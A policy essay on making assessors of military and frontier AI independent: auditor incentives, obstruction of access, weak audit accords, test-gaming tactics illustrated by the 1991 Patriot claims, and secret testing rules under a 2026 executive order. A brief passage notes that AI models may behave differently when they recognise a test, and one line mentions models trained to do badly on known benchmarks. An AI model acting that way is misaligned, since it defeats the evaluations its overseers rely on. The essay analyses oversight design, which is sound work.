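Simple arithmetic shows why the old system produced so many false reports. Consider an assessor who cares only about money. An honest but critical report may cost it future work, while a false one may bring a penalty. It will report honestly if

chance of detection × penalty > drop in the chance of rehire × value of the contract.

Suppose an assessor's next contract is worth $2 million, and a critical report cuts the chance of getting it by 50 percentage points. The expected loss from writing that report is 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million. If a false report has a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $1 million ÷ 0.1, or $10 million, to deter one.

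This is five times the value of the contract, and a small testing firm could not pay it. If losing $3 million would bankrupt the firm, a larger fine adds no deterrence, and the chance of detection would have to rise above one in three. The next table shows how the minimum penalty changes with other assumptions.

| Change to the example | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| The chance of detection doubles to 20 per cent | $5 million |
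| The assessor hopes for five such contracts instead of one | $50 million |
| A lottery decides who gets the next contract | Nothing |

Random assignment removes the loss an assessor would face for a harsh report, while the other changes outweigh it. The assessor has the same chance of being chosen in the next draw whether this report is favourable or harsh, so the right-hand side of the condition falls to zero and even a small penalty satisfies it. Some penalty is still necessary because an assessor can save money by inventing results, and a supplier can offer a bribe.

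Real assessors also care about their reputations, and many would tell the truth even if it lost them money. The condition helps identify arrangements in which telling the truth means losing money.

### Few assessors and one dominant buyer

Gujarat had enough auditors for a lottery, and its regulator wanted accurate reports. Military AI may lack both conditions.

Few firms can test a targeting model, and fewer have staff with security clearances. If only three firms qualify and two of them have recently worked for the supplier, drawing lots is pointless because only one firm is left. Penalties are also weaker in a small market, because an overseer can't easily ban a firm it needs. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving large companies with only three big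 auditors. A ministry could enlarge the pool by paying universities and laboratories to train assessors and by giving them security clearances in advance, though this would take years.

Pressure from the buyer is harder to prevent. In Gujarat the plant wanted a false report and the regulator didn't, but a defence ministry may want the same answer as its supplier. The ministry is also the largest customer for this kind of testing. If it runs the pool, it can drop a firm that writes harsh reports, so the firm again risks losing work. Suppose membership of the pool is worth $6 million to a firm over several years, and a critical report raises the chance of removal by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is $1.2 million, so if 10 per cent of false reports are detected, the penalty for one must exceed $12 million. On these invented figures, random assignment by the ministry would leave the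 assessor with more to lose from a critical report than before. Another body, such as the national auditor, should therefore run the pool and remove firms only for proven errors.

Back-checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where the agency could put another probe in the same chimney two weeks later. Repeating a live drone test may need the same range, weather and crew, and by then the supplier may have updated the model. Some military assessments are easier to repeat, and a ministry that wants to try the Gujarat method should start with those. For example, a second team can rerun a frozen copy of a targeting model on the same images for little money, or reread the same strike logs.

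Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. If a minister overrides every bad finding, suppliers have no reason to improve their systems, however honest the assessors are.

### Clearances and refused documents

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular document, the holder must also have a "need to know", which is usually decided by the office that owns the information. The most secret programmes further restrict access to a list of named people.

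An assessed party can use each of these steps to keep an assessor out without refusing an assessment. It can let an application sit for a year, or approve the person and then decide that they don't need to see the logs for the job. US courts offer little help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an employment board could not review the merits of a refusal. A Pentagon agency carries out most federal background checks, including those for other departments.

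Clearance offices are right to be cautious, since one disloyal assessor with a copy of a targeting model could do great harm. The strong version keeps the check, but a security office outside the programme decides whether the assessor is trustworthy, and the assessor decides what is relevant. The weak version combines these two decisions. A deadline and written reasons for refusals make it harder to obstruct assessors through delay. Since vetting is slow (Anthropic's took 18 months), a ministry should clear its assessors before a case arises.

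Assessed parties can also withhold documents from assessors who already have clearances. Common methods include calling a document a draft, defining the assessor's subject narrowly, and sending every request through one busy official. Under strong access rules, the law gives assessors access by default and lists the few grounds for refusal. A named official must sign each refusal, and the legislature gets a copy.

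### The nuclear safety board and Order 140.1

The nuclear safety board shows how this can go wrong even for an assessor with a good statute. Congress created it in 1988, after years of safety problems at the weapons plants. The board investigates and makes recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in public, but it can't shut a plant, so its influence depends almost entirely on what it can see. The law entitled it to "ready access" to the facilities, staff and information it considered necessary.

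In May 2018 the Energy Department replaced its rules for dealing with the board. The new rules, Order 140.1, restricted access in four ways:

- They defined public health and safety as the safety of people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers.
- They put the less hazardous nuclear facilities beyond the board's reach.
- They let officials withhold documents written before the department had made a decision.
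- They routed contacts through department officials, so that the department and its contractors would speak with one voice.

The department argued that the previous rules were out of date and that the order only clarified responsibilities. It also wanted its staff to be free to argue before a decision. That concern is reasonable, because engineers may stop writing down their doubts if every draft goes to an outside critic. But an assessor can also learn from drafts that someone warned of a danger and a manager deleted the warning. The narrow definition of safety is harder to defend, since an accident with plutonium would probably hurt workers first.

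Under the order, officials at the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians assemble and dismantle warheads, stopped the board's staff from sitting in on safety experts' deliberations, which the staff had previously attended. The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute, and held public hearings on it from August 2018.

In December 2019, about 19 months after the order, Congress changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and made clear that the board's work covers employees and contractors. The department could now refuse information only to a person who lacked a clearance or did not need the information for their duties. The department revised its order the following year.

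The board recovered its access partly because the order was public, so anyone could compare it with the law. Its staff also knew what they had been able to see before. A new assessor of military AI would have no earlier access to compare with, and might not notice what was missing.

Similar restrictions could look innocent in a rule about AI. A ministry could define safety as the safety of its own troops, which would leave out civilians near a target. It could exempt software that only "supports" decisions, or treat every model as a draft until the day it enters service. A delay of 19 months would be much more serious for AI, because a supplier may replace a model many times in that period. An access law for military AI should therefore let the assessor suspend its approval of a system until the documents arrive, which would give the assessed party a reason not to delay.

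### The auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The White House's December statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX instead. The accord asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses both, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

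The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors and will aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

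*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, addresses the six choices more fully. It has more than 40 contributors, led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, and calls for outside experts to verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI companies.

| Choice | White House accord | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and assignment | The company hires the auditor | Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor |
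| Term | Not stated | Cooling-off periods for people who change sides |
| Dismissal | No protection | A separate body could discipline auditors or revoke their accreditation |
| Pay | No rules on who pays or how | Auditors disclose financial ties, and alternatives to payment by the company need urgent study |
| Access | Not stated | Deep access to non-public information, including models, records and staff |

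The accord is weak on every row of the table. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help to design a company's safety controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's wording supports the criticism. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause requiring auditors to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Since the company designs the controls, it also decides what "as intended" means. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

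The accord also fails the incentive condition, because it gives auditors no financial reason to be honest, though they may well be. A company can replace an auditor whose report it dislikes, so the auditor's expected loss from an unfavourable report may be large. The expected penalty for a false report is close to zero, because the accord sets no penalty and nobody checks the auditor's work.

Emil Michael is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines, according to Stan. Michael is the Pentagon under secretary who supervises the department's AI office and who negotiated with Anthropic over the company's contract. This is a further concern for military AI because, if the task force later helps choose auditors or approve standards, one of the largest buyers of these models will have a say in those decisions.

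*Frontier AI Auditing* is much stronger on access. It defines four levels of assurance, according to how far an auditor has to rely on what the company discloses. The first matches the best current practice. The second requires more non-public information and is the near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. So an auditor hired in 2026 can't promise that a company has hidden nothing important. The paper suggests letting a few members of the audit team read secrets on site if they are too sensitive to copy. This arrangement would also suit classified work.

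The proposal does less about pay than the Gujarat reforms did. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The suggested "auditor of auditors" resembles the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee American financial auditors, although companies still choose and pay those auditors. Such a body helps by making detection more likely and penalties higher, but assigning assessors by lottery would stop them from losing business when they report honestly. The proposal would also have the government approve the body's standards. For military systems, that approval should come from the legislature, because a defence ministry could otherwise lower the pass mark for products it wants to buy.

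The six companies could adopt the most important Gujarat reforms without a new law. Each could pay its audit fee into a common fund, and an outside body could draw an auditor for each company from a qualified list. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from the firms it oversees. Such a body could draw the auditors, provided that the companies could neither appoint its managers nor remove an auditor from the list.

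## Setting tests that are hard to game

An assessor whom nobody can dismiss or underpay may still run a test that proves very little if the assessed party has shaped the test. A supplier or programme office can shape a test in five ways, most of which don't require lying.

### Defining the system out of scope

A system that falls outside a framework's definitions doesn't have to be tested under that framework. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". That definition allowed it to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the ministry chose the wording for that political purpose. The ministry softened the definition in 2022.

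The American definition is much broader, covering any weapon that selects and engages its own targets. Lundgren and Wood object that this includes landmines and some missiles that armies have used for decades. An office that must review all of those alongside new AI will be tempted to grant exemptions.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that definitions based on "full autonomy" exclude most of the systems that armies already use. They would ask two questions about what the system does, and apply extra oversight if the answer to both is yes:

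1. Does the system need machine learning to work, with the risks that this brings, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar places?
2. Does the machine learning contribute to a decision to use lethal force, or to advice about one, whether or not a person approves it?

Maven meets both conditions, though the Pentagon's directive probably doesn't require senior review for it. But a supplier could claim that its product would work without the machine learning. The questions also leave out dangerous weapons that run on older kinds of software, so a system that gets a "no" should still go through the ordinary tests.

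*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, similarly recommends that the Pentagon list the characteristics that make AI systems hard to test and look for those, instead of relying on a broad definition or on what vendors and programme offices report. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI, since testers may otherwise not know. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. A rule should name both, because a supplier could describe Maven as either.

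The usual sign of this kind of gaming is a new label on unchanged software. A ministry with hundreds of AI projects and almost none in scope should also raise suspicion. The remedy is to treat every system as covered until the assessor decides, using the list of characteristics, that it isn't.

### Lowering the standard

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the AI industry's use of the word "safety" is weakening long-standing thresholds for defence systems. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide, through its elected institutions, how much of it to accept.

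Engineers can then express the accepted risk as a failure rate. One common scale has four Safety Integrity Levels. A device at level 1, the lowest, fails 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At level 4, that falls to 0.01 per cent or less.

According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies have kept this tradition's vocabulary but dropped much of its content. A traditional safety case had to show that a system met an existing threshold, whereas Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to help set the threshold. "Red-teaming" has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers, without reference to any specific job. Companies also cite general benchmarks, such as puzzles, which reveal little about how a model would select targets. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. An official who hears the familiar terms may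 therefore wrongly believe that an AI system has met the traditional standard.

The argument about vocabulary is convincing, and an assessor can act on it by asking what failure rate, use and environment the word "safe" refers to. The evidence that thresholds have fallen is weaker. Khlaaf and West cite the Israeli army's use of poorly tested models in Gaza, but they don't identify a defence programme that lowered a numerical pass mark. The AI companies also didn't write their frameworks as standards for targeting software.

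One reply is that the old thresholds fit general-purpose models badly. A Safety Integrity Level describes how often a device fails at one defined job, but a language model does thousands of jobs and has no single failure rate. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want stricter oversight, say that current certification procedures offer little clarity on how to measure AI. ARI, an American policy group, explains in a 2026 paper that older weapons such as the Patriot air defence missile run on fixed rules that engineers can trace. Engineers can therefore read the code as well as run tests. With a trained model, far more of the evidence has to come from trials, and the stricter Safety Integrity Levels require an enormous number of them.

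The other reply is that moving slowly is worse than fielding AI before resolving every question about its safety. ARI, which disagrees, describes this as the Pentagon's position under two administrations. Khlaaf and West concede that agreeing on an acceptable level of risk can take years or even decades.

The first reply is right about models but much less convincing about their uses. Once an army uses a model to rank targets, the job is defined and someone can count the errors, which is what Khlaaf and West want. The second reply may well be right in a particular war, but it is a reason for a named official to override a failed test and accept the risk openly. If the ministry lowers the pass mark instead, the record shows a pass and nobody can tell what risk the ministry took.

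A pass mark that changes after the results arrive is a sign that the test is being gamed. To prevent this, a body outside the programme should set the mark in writing before testing starts. Anyone who changes it later should have to give a reason and publish the existing results under both the old and new marks.

### Choosing easy conditions

Maven's first image-recognition models were trained mainly on footage of the war in Afghanistan. According to ARI, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the Pentagon tried to use them to track refugees' movements, but they were of little help until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. A test on Afghan footage would not have revealed this problem.

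Training a model on varied data does not fully solve the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model trained on many landscapes that its developers test only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it to do better there, they may make it worse in the tropics, where they do not test it.

Averages can hide the same weakness. Suppose a drone fails critically in 1 per cent of easy scenes and 30 per cent of hard ones, such as a street in smoke. If nine-tenths of the test scenes are easy, its overall failure rate is

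(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 per cent.

If half the scenes in the real war are hard, the rate rises to 15.5 per cent. A supplier who removes the hard scenes from the test can report 1 per cent without falsifying any results.

A long run of perfect scores suggests that the test conditions were too easy, as does a report that doesn't list the conditions it left out. The people who will use the system should help write the list of conditions, and the assessor should report a separate result for each one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends tests designed for each theatre of war and led by the government rather than by vendors. But it would have the Pentagon's AI office run them, which would again mean that Maven's builder assesses Maven.

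### Repeating until a pass

Suppose a system fails critically in 2 per cent of scenarios, and the test requires 50 trials without a critical failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of a pass is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent.

Now suppose the developer may run five such campaigns and report only the best. The chance that at least one of them is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90 per cent.

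The system is as dangerous as before, but it will now almost certainly pass. If the developer had to report all 250 trials, the chance of a clean record would be 0.98²⁵⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

Fifty trials are also too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 2 per cent. That takes 149 trials without a failure, the smallest number that a system with a 2 per cent failure rate would pass less than 5 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ < 0.05). The same calculation gives 299 trials for a rate below 1 per cent, and nearly 30,000 for a rate below 0.01 per cent, the threshold for Safety Integrity Level 4.

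A strict rule can be unfair to a good system, as the last column of this table shows.

| Test plan | Chance that a system failing 2% of the time passes | Chance that a system failing 0.5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trials, no failures | 36% | 78% |
| Best of five such campaigns | 90% | Over 99% |
| 149 trials, no failures | 5% | 47% |
| 236 trials, at most one failure | 5% | 67% |

Under the 149-trial plan, a system with a quarter of the failure rate the standard allows would still fail the test more often than not, and its developer would understandably want to try again. A longer test that allows one failure is fairer to the developer and protects the army equally well, as long as the assessor chooses it in advance.

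These figures assume that the campaigns are independent. If the developer runs an unchanged model through the same 50 scenes five times, the results will barely change, and the 90 per cent falls back towards 36. Yang and Chen (2026) study this effect in public rankings of language models in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on such a ranking and published the best. On Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions, choosing the best of 27 related versions inflates a result about as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The effect can still be large, and in a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

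A single test campaign is also weaker when its trials are not independent. If all 149 trials take place on the same road in the same weather, they provide far less evidence than 149 independent trials would.

A developer who finds a fault, fixes it and tests again is acting properly, not gaming the test. But trials of the old version don't count for the new one, and repeated attempts still give a bad system more chances to pass. If a developer submits five versions that each fail 2 per cent of the time, and each must complete 149 trials without a failure, the chance that at least one passes is 22 per cent. Each version would need 228 clean trials to bring this back to about 5 per cent.

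An assessor can check for unreported test runs by looking for gaps in the run numbers or by comparing the reported runs with the test range's bookings. The remedy is to count every run, including any left out of the report.

### Redefining success: the Patriot in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and the US Army fired Patriots to stop them. On television, the Patriots seemed to hit almost every Scud. For more than a year afterward, officials kept scaling back their claims about how well the Patriots had worked.

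| Date | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98%) |
| After the war | Officials testifying to Congress | 96% |
| December 1991 | Army | Over 80% success in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, with high confidence that 25% of warheads were destroyed |
| September 1992 | GAO, the congressional auditor | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in 9% of engagements |

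Part of the fall came from better evidence, but the definition of success also kept changing. According to Mitchell's *Placebo Defense* (2000), an Army general eventually explained that a "successful intercept" had meant only that "a Patriot and Scud had passed in the sky". By early 1992 the Patriot's project manager was counting an intercept as a success if the missile disabled the warhead or pushed it outside the protected area. The Israelis counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), the GAO's testimony to Congress.

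The evidence was poor as well. The Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" even if the missile had exploded at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to work. The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as proof that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. One engineer had spent a total of 24 days looking for such damage in Saudi Arabia. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after people had filled in the craters. His draft report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the project manager cited it for all of them. Davis also found several cases in which Patriot crews claimed to have destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

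The Army and Raytheon, which made the Patriot missile, assessed its performance themselves. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, lists nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices on the team, along with Raytheon staff. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. The team left out how many Patriots the Army had fired, and the deputy project manager told the GAO that this number was irrelevant. The committee found that at least 45 per cent of the 158 missiles fired had gone after debris or false targets.

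GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) counted a case towards its 9 per cent only if there was evidence such as a recovered Scud containing Patriot fragments, or radar data showing that the Scud had suddenly slowed amid debris. It found weaker evidence for another 16 per cent. Summaries differ on what the 9 per cent is a share of, but it is most likely a share of all engagements, because the two figures then add up to the Army's own 25 per cent.

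None of this proves that the Patriot missed the other Scuds, and the GAO concluded that the data to settle the question did not exist. The Army's best-known critic, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, relied heavily on television footage, which experts told the GAO (1992) was not reliable evidence either. The House committee thought Bush probably did not know his claim was false, and mainly blamed the confusion of war and misleading signals from the computer. Much of the error was therefore probably honest at first. But the claims helped to justify larger budgets for missile defence, and the people who kept revising them had an interest in the programme.

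Claims about the Patriot missile's success remained simple percentages while the verb kept changing, from "intercepted" to "hit" to "destroyed", which was a warning sign. To prevent this, the assessor should define success before the first shot and say what evidence will establish it. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, suggested that the Army add categories for a probable kill, a probable miss and an unknown result. The unknown category is especially useful because without it an assessor has to count every doubtful case as a success or a failure.

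The Patriot also shows how much wartime conditions can differ from test conditions. The Army reported complete success in its engineering tests before the war. But the Iraqi Scuds flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with at most 5,900 for the Soviet missiles the Patriot was meant to stop. The Patriot's designers had also expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem*. A battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, ran for more than 100 hours while a small timing error grew, until the radar looked in the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers.

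### Four rules for a test plan

The first rule is to register the test in advance. Before the first trial, the assessor should deposit a short plan with someone outside the programme, such as the national auditor. It should state:

- the exact version of the software, identified by its hash;
- the intended use and conditions, including any that the test leaves out and why;
- the number of trials and how many failures the system may have;
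- what counts as a critical failure, and what evidence will decide it;
- who may declare a trial void, and on what grounds.

The last item matters because a developer who has to report every failure may start calling failures malfunctions of the range.

The second rule is to report every run, including void ones. The test equipment should send its logs straight to the office that holds the plan, so that the office doesn't have to trust anyone to hand them over. Whoever declares a trial void should do so before seeing the score.

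Third, the assessor should keep the scenarios secret. The supplier needs to know the conditions and the pass mark to build a suitable product, but it shouldn't see the particular scenes. This prevents the trick in which the supplier trained its drone on the only twelve vehicles the range used. After a failure, the supplier will need to see what went wrong, so the assessor should show it the scene and then replace it. This makes secrecy expensive, because someone has to keep producing new scenes.

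Recent AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test, and keeping the scenarios secret can't fully solve this problem. An assessor should therefore treat a pass as provisional until records from real use are consistent with it.

The fourth rule is to retest after updates. The Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after a substantial change, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it doesn't define "substantial". A supplier could therefore call every update minor. A better rule would specify which changes trigger a retest. Any change to the trained model should require new simulated tests using fresh, secret scenarios, which cost fairly little to run. A new sensor, type of target or theatre should also require new live trials.

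Urgent fixes need an exception. The Army changed the Patriot's software twice after the Scud attacks began, and waiting for 149 trials each time would have been foolish. A commander should be able to install an urgent fix at once, under a temporary approval that expires after perhaps 30 days unless the assessor has tested the new version.

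## Publishing findings and checking for capture

A good test plan protects a finding only until the assessor signs it. After that, a minister can still delay the finding, publish a summary that omits the worst part, or field the system anyway. The rules for this stage should be set before anyone knows the result.

### From finding to publication

The framework should fix the release date when the assessment begins, for example at 60 days after the assessor signs. The assessor then publishes on that date unless an official issues a public notice giving a reason for delay and a new date. After the Minab strike, Hegseth kept the choice of date for himself, so outsiders could not tell whether the inquiry was slow or was being delayed for convenience. Some delays are justified. For example, details that would show an enemy how to fool a drone already in service should wait until engineers have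 fixed the fault.

The assessor should write the public and secret versions of its findings at the same time. The public version can usually include the standard, the result and the decision that followed, and leave out images, radio frequencies and locations. Someone with a clearance who works outside the ministry should compare the two versions, because a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, it could include a drone's failure rate in daylight but leave out a much higher rate in smoke. If the smoke figure is too sensitive to publish, the assessor can say in the summary that it found a serious weakness and has withheld the details.

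An official who overrides an adverse finding should sign a statement of the reasons, the extra precautions and the date the override expires. The overseer should then publish a yearly count of overrides next to the number of adverse findings, since five overrides out of six findings are much worse than five out of 100. The review body proposed for AI companies would show its count only to the company's AI staff. A state has little reason to keep its count that private, because an enemy couldn't learn anything about a particular weapon from it.

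A minister can keep the number of overrides low by persuading the assessor to soften a finding before signing it. The file should therefore record every change between the draft and the final version, and who asked for it. Some overrides will turn out to be right. If the overseer records whether each system later failed in the way the assessor predicted, everyone will have a better idea of whose judgement to trust after a few years.

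### A route for staff who object

Sometimes a manager hides a problem before it becomes a finding, and only the staff know. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a journalist classified documents about American drone strikes. In July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Five months later The New York Times published an investigation based on the Pentagon's own records of civilian deaths. According to Common Dreams (2021), a progressive news site, the investigation confirmed many of the earlier reports by Hale and other whistleblowers.

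Governments have good reason to stop people from handing secrets to the press, since a leaker often can't judge what an enemy will learn. But they need to offer an effective, lawful way to report concerns. American law protects members of the armed forces who take a complaint to an inspector general or a member of Congress. The president can dismiss an inspector general, so staff should always be able to go to the legislature instead. Both the inspector general's office and the legislature need people with the clearances to read the evidence.

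Retaliation against staff who object is rarely obvious. The ministry gives the objector a dull posting or withdraws a clearance, and cites an ordinary reason. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that for two years after an objection the ministry has to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. A few poor employees will use this rule to protect themselves, but that is tolerable. Staff should also be able to attach a signed dissent to the finding itself, as the Douma dispute suggests.

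### Secret criteria: the executive order of June 2026

The US government's testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is an example of testing under rules that outsiders cannot see. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order covers hacking ability, not targeting software, but several of the companies concerned also supply the Pentagon.

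The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

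The order classified the benchmark but had no provision for classifying the framework. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and went through it with selected companies, but did not publish it. An official said of such documents that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

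OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on a draft of the framework. They reportedly won a promise that the government would not interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites Politico for this, adds that the framework covers only proprietary models. Consulting the companies was sensible because they know how a clumsy rule could disrupt their work. But independent researchers had no chance to comment, so the companies being assessed had more influence over the rules than anyone else outside government. The final version also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

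Officials told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, arguing in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that the unit's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

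Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, though no law authorised it to do so. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for the framework to be published that month.

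The government refused on 30 October, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), but supplied a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The table draws on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

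| Withheld record | Government's grounds | How convincing |
|---|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for presidential, internal or legal advice | Reasonable for technical details, weak for who decides and how |
| A draft of an executive order, dated 24 May | The same privileges for advice | Normal for a draft, but the government says this is the record that covers its legal authority |
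| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | National security, the 2015 law and business confidentiality | Reasonable for names taken from customer lists, but not for how the government selects partners |

The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, unless someone classified the framework later or part of it was always secret. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the grounds.

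There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which hacking skills worry Washington most. Neither reason applies to the deadlines, the rules on conflicts of interest or a company's right to appeal. A military framework could publish all of these and keep only its test scenarios secret. The Vaughn index is also worth copying because it shows what kind of document exists without revealing its contents.

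### Does the voluntary framework work as licensing?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the government approved a wider release.

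Conner (2026), in the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. He made the argument at more length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, where he works. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has watched the government pull a rival's product will treat a request as an order. The Center usually sides with Democrats, but the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

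The White House denies it. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and PBS News reported that officials wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

His description of the effect is still persuasive. A developer may legally ignore the framework, but few would risk it after June. Outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike, and that matters more than whether to call this licensing. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when it lost its models, and some people suspected revenge. If the government had applied the same published threshold to every company, it could have answered them by pointing to that threshold.

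### Advice or a power to block

The order formally gives the government early access but no veto, though the export controls acted as one in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* sharply criticizes how arbitrarily the government acted in that episode, but agrees that it should be able to block unsafe releases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is the sort of foundation a mandatory system would need.

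The argument for letting assessors advise on a weapon but not veto it is that they see only part of the problem. Suppose new software mislabels 2 per cent of buildings, and the limit is 1 per cent. If the officers who now do the work by hand mislabel 4 per cent, blocking the software will kill more civilians. The commander, unlike the assessor, also has to answer for soldiers who die waiting for equipment. As with the proposed company review body, a veto would give managers more reason to fill the assessment office with allies or press it to soften its findings.

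The case for a block is that in wartime a minister can nearly always find a reason to go ahead and ignore an advisory finding. A later correction can't help people who have already died. Armies also use their weapons most in war, so safeguards that lapse in wartime are missing when they would do the most good.

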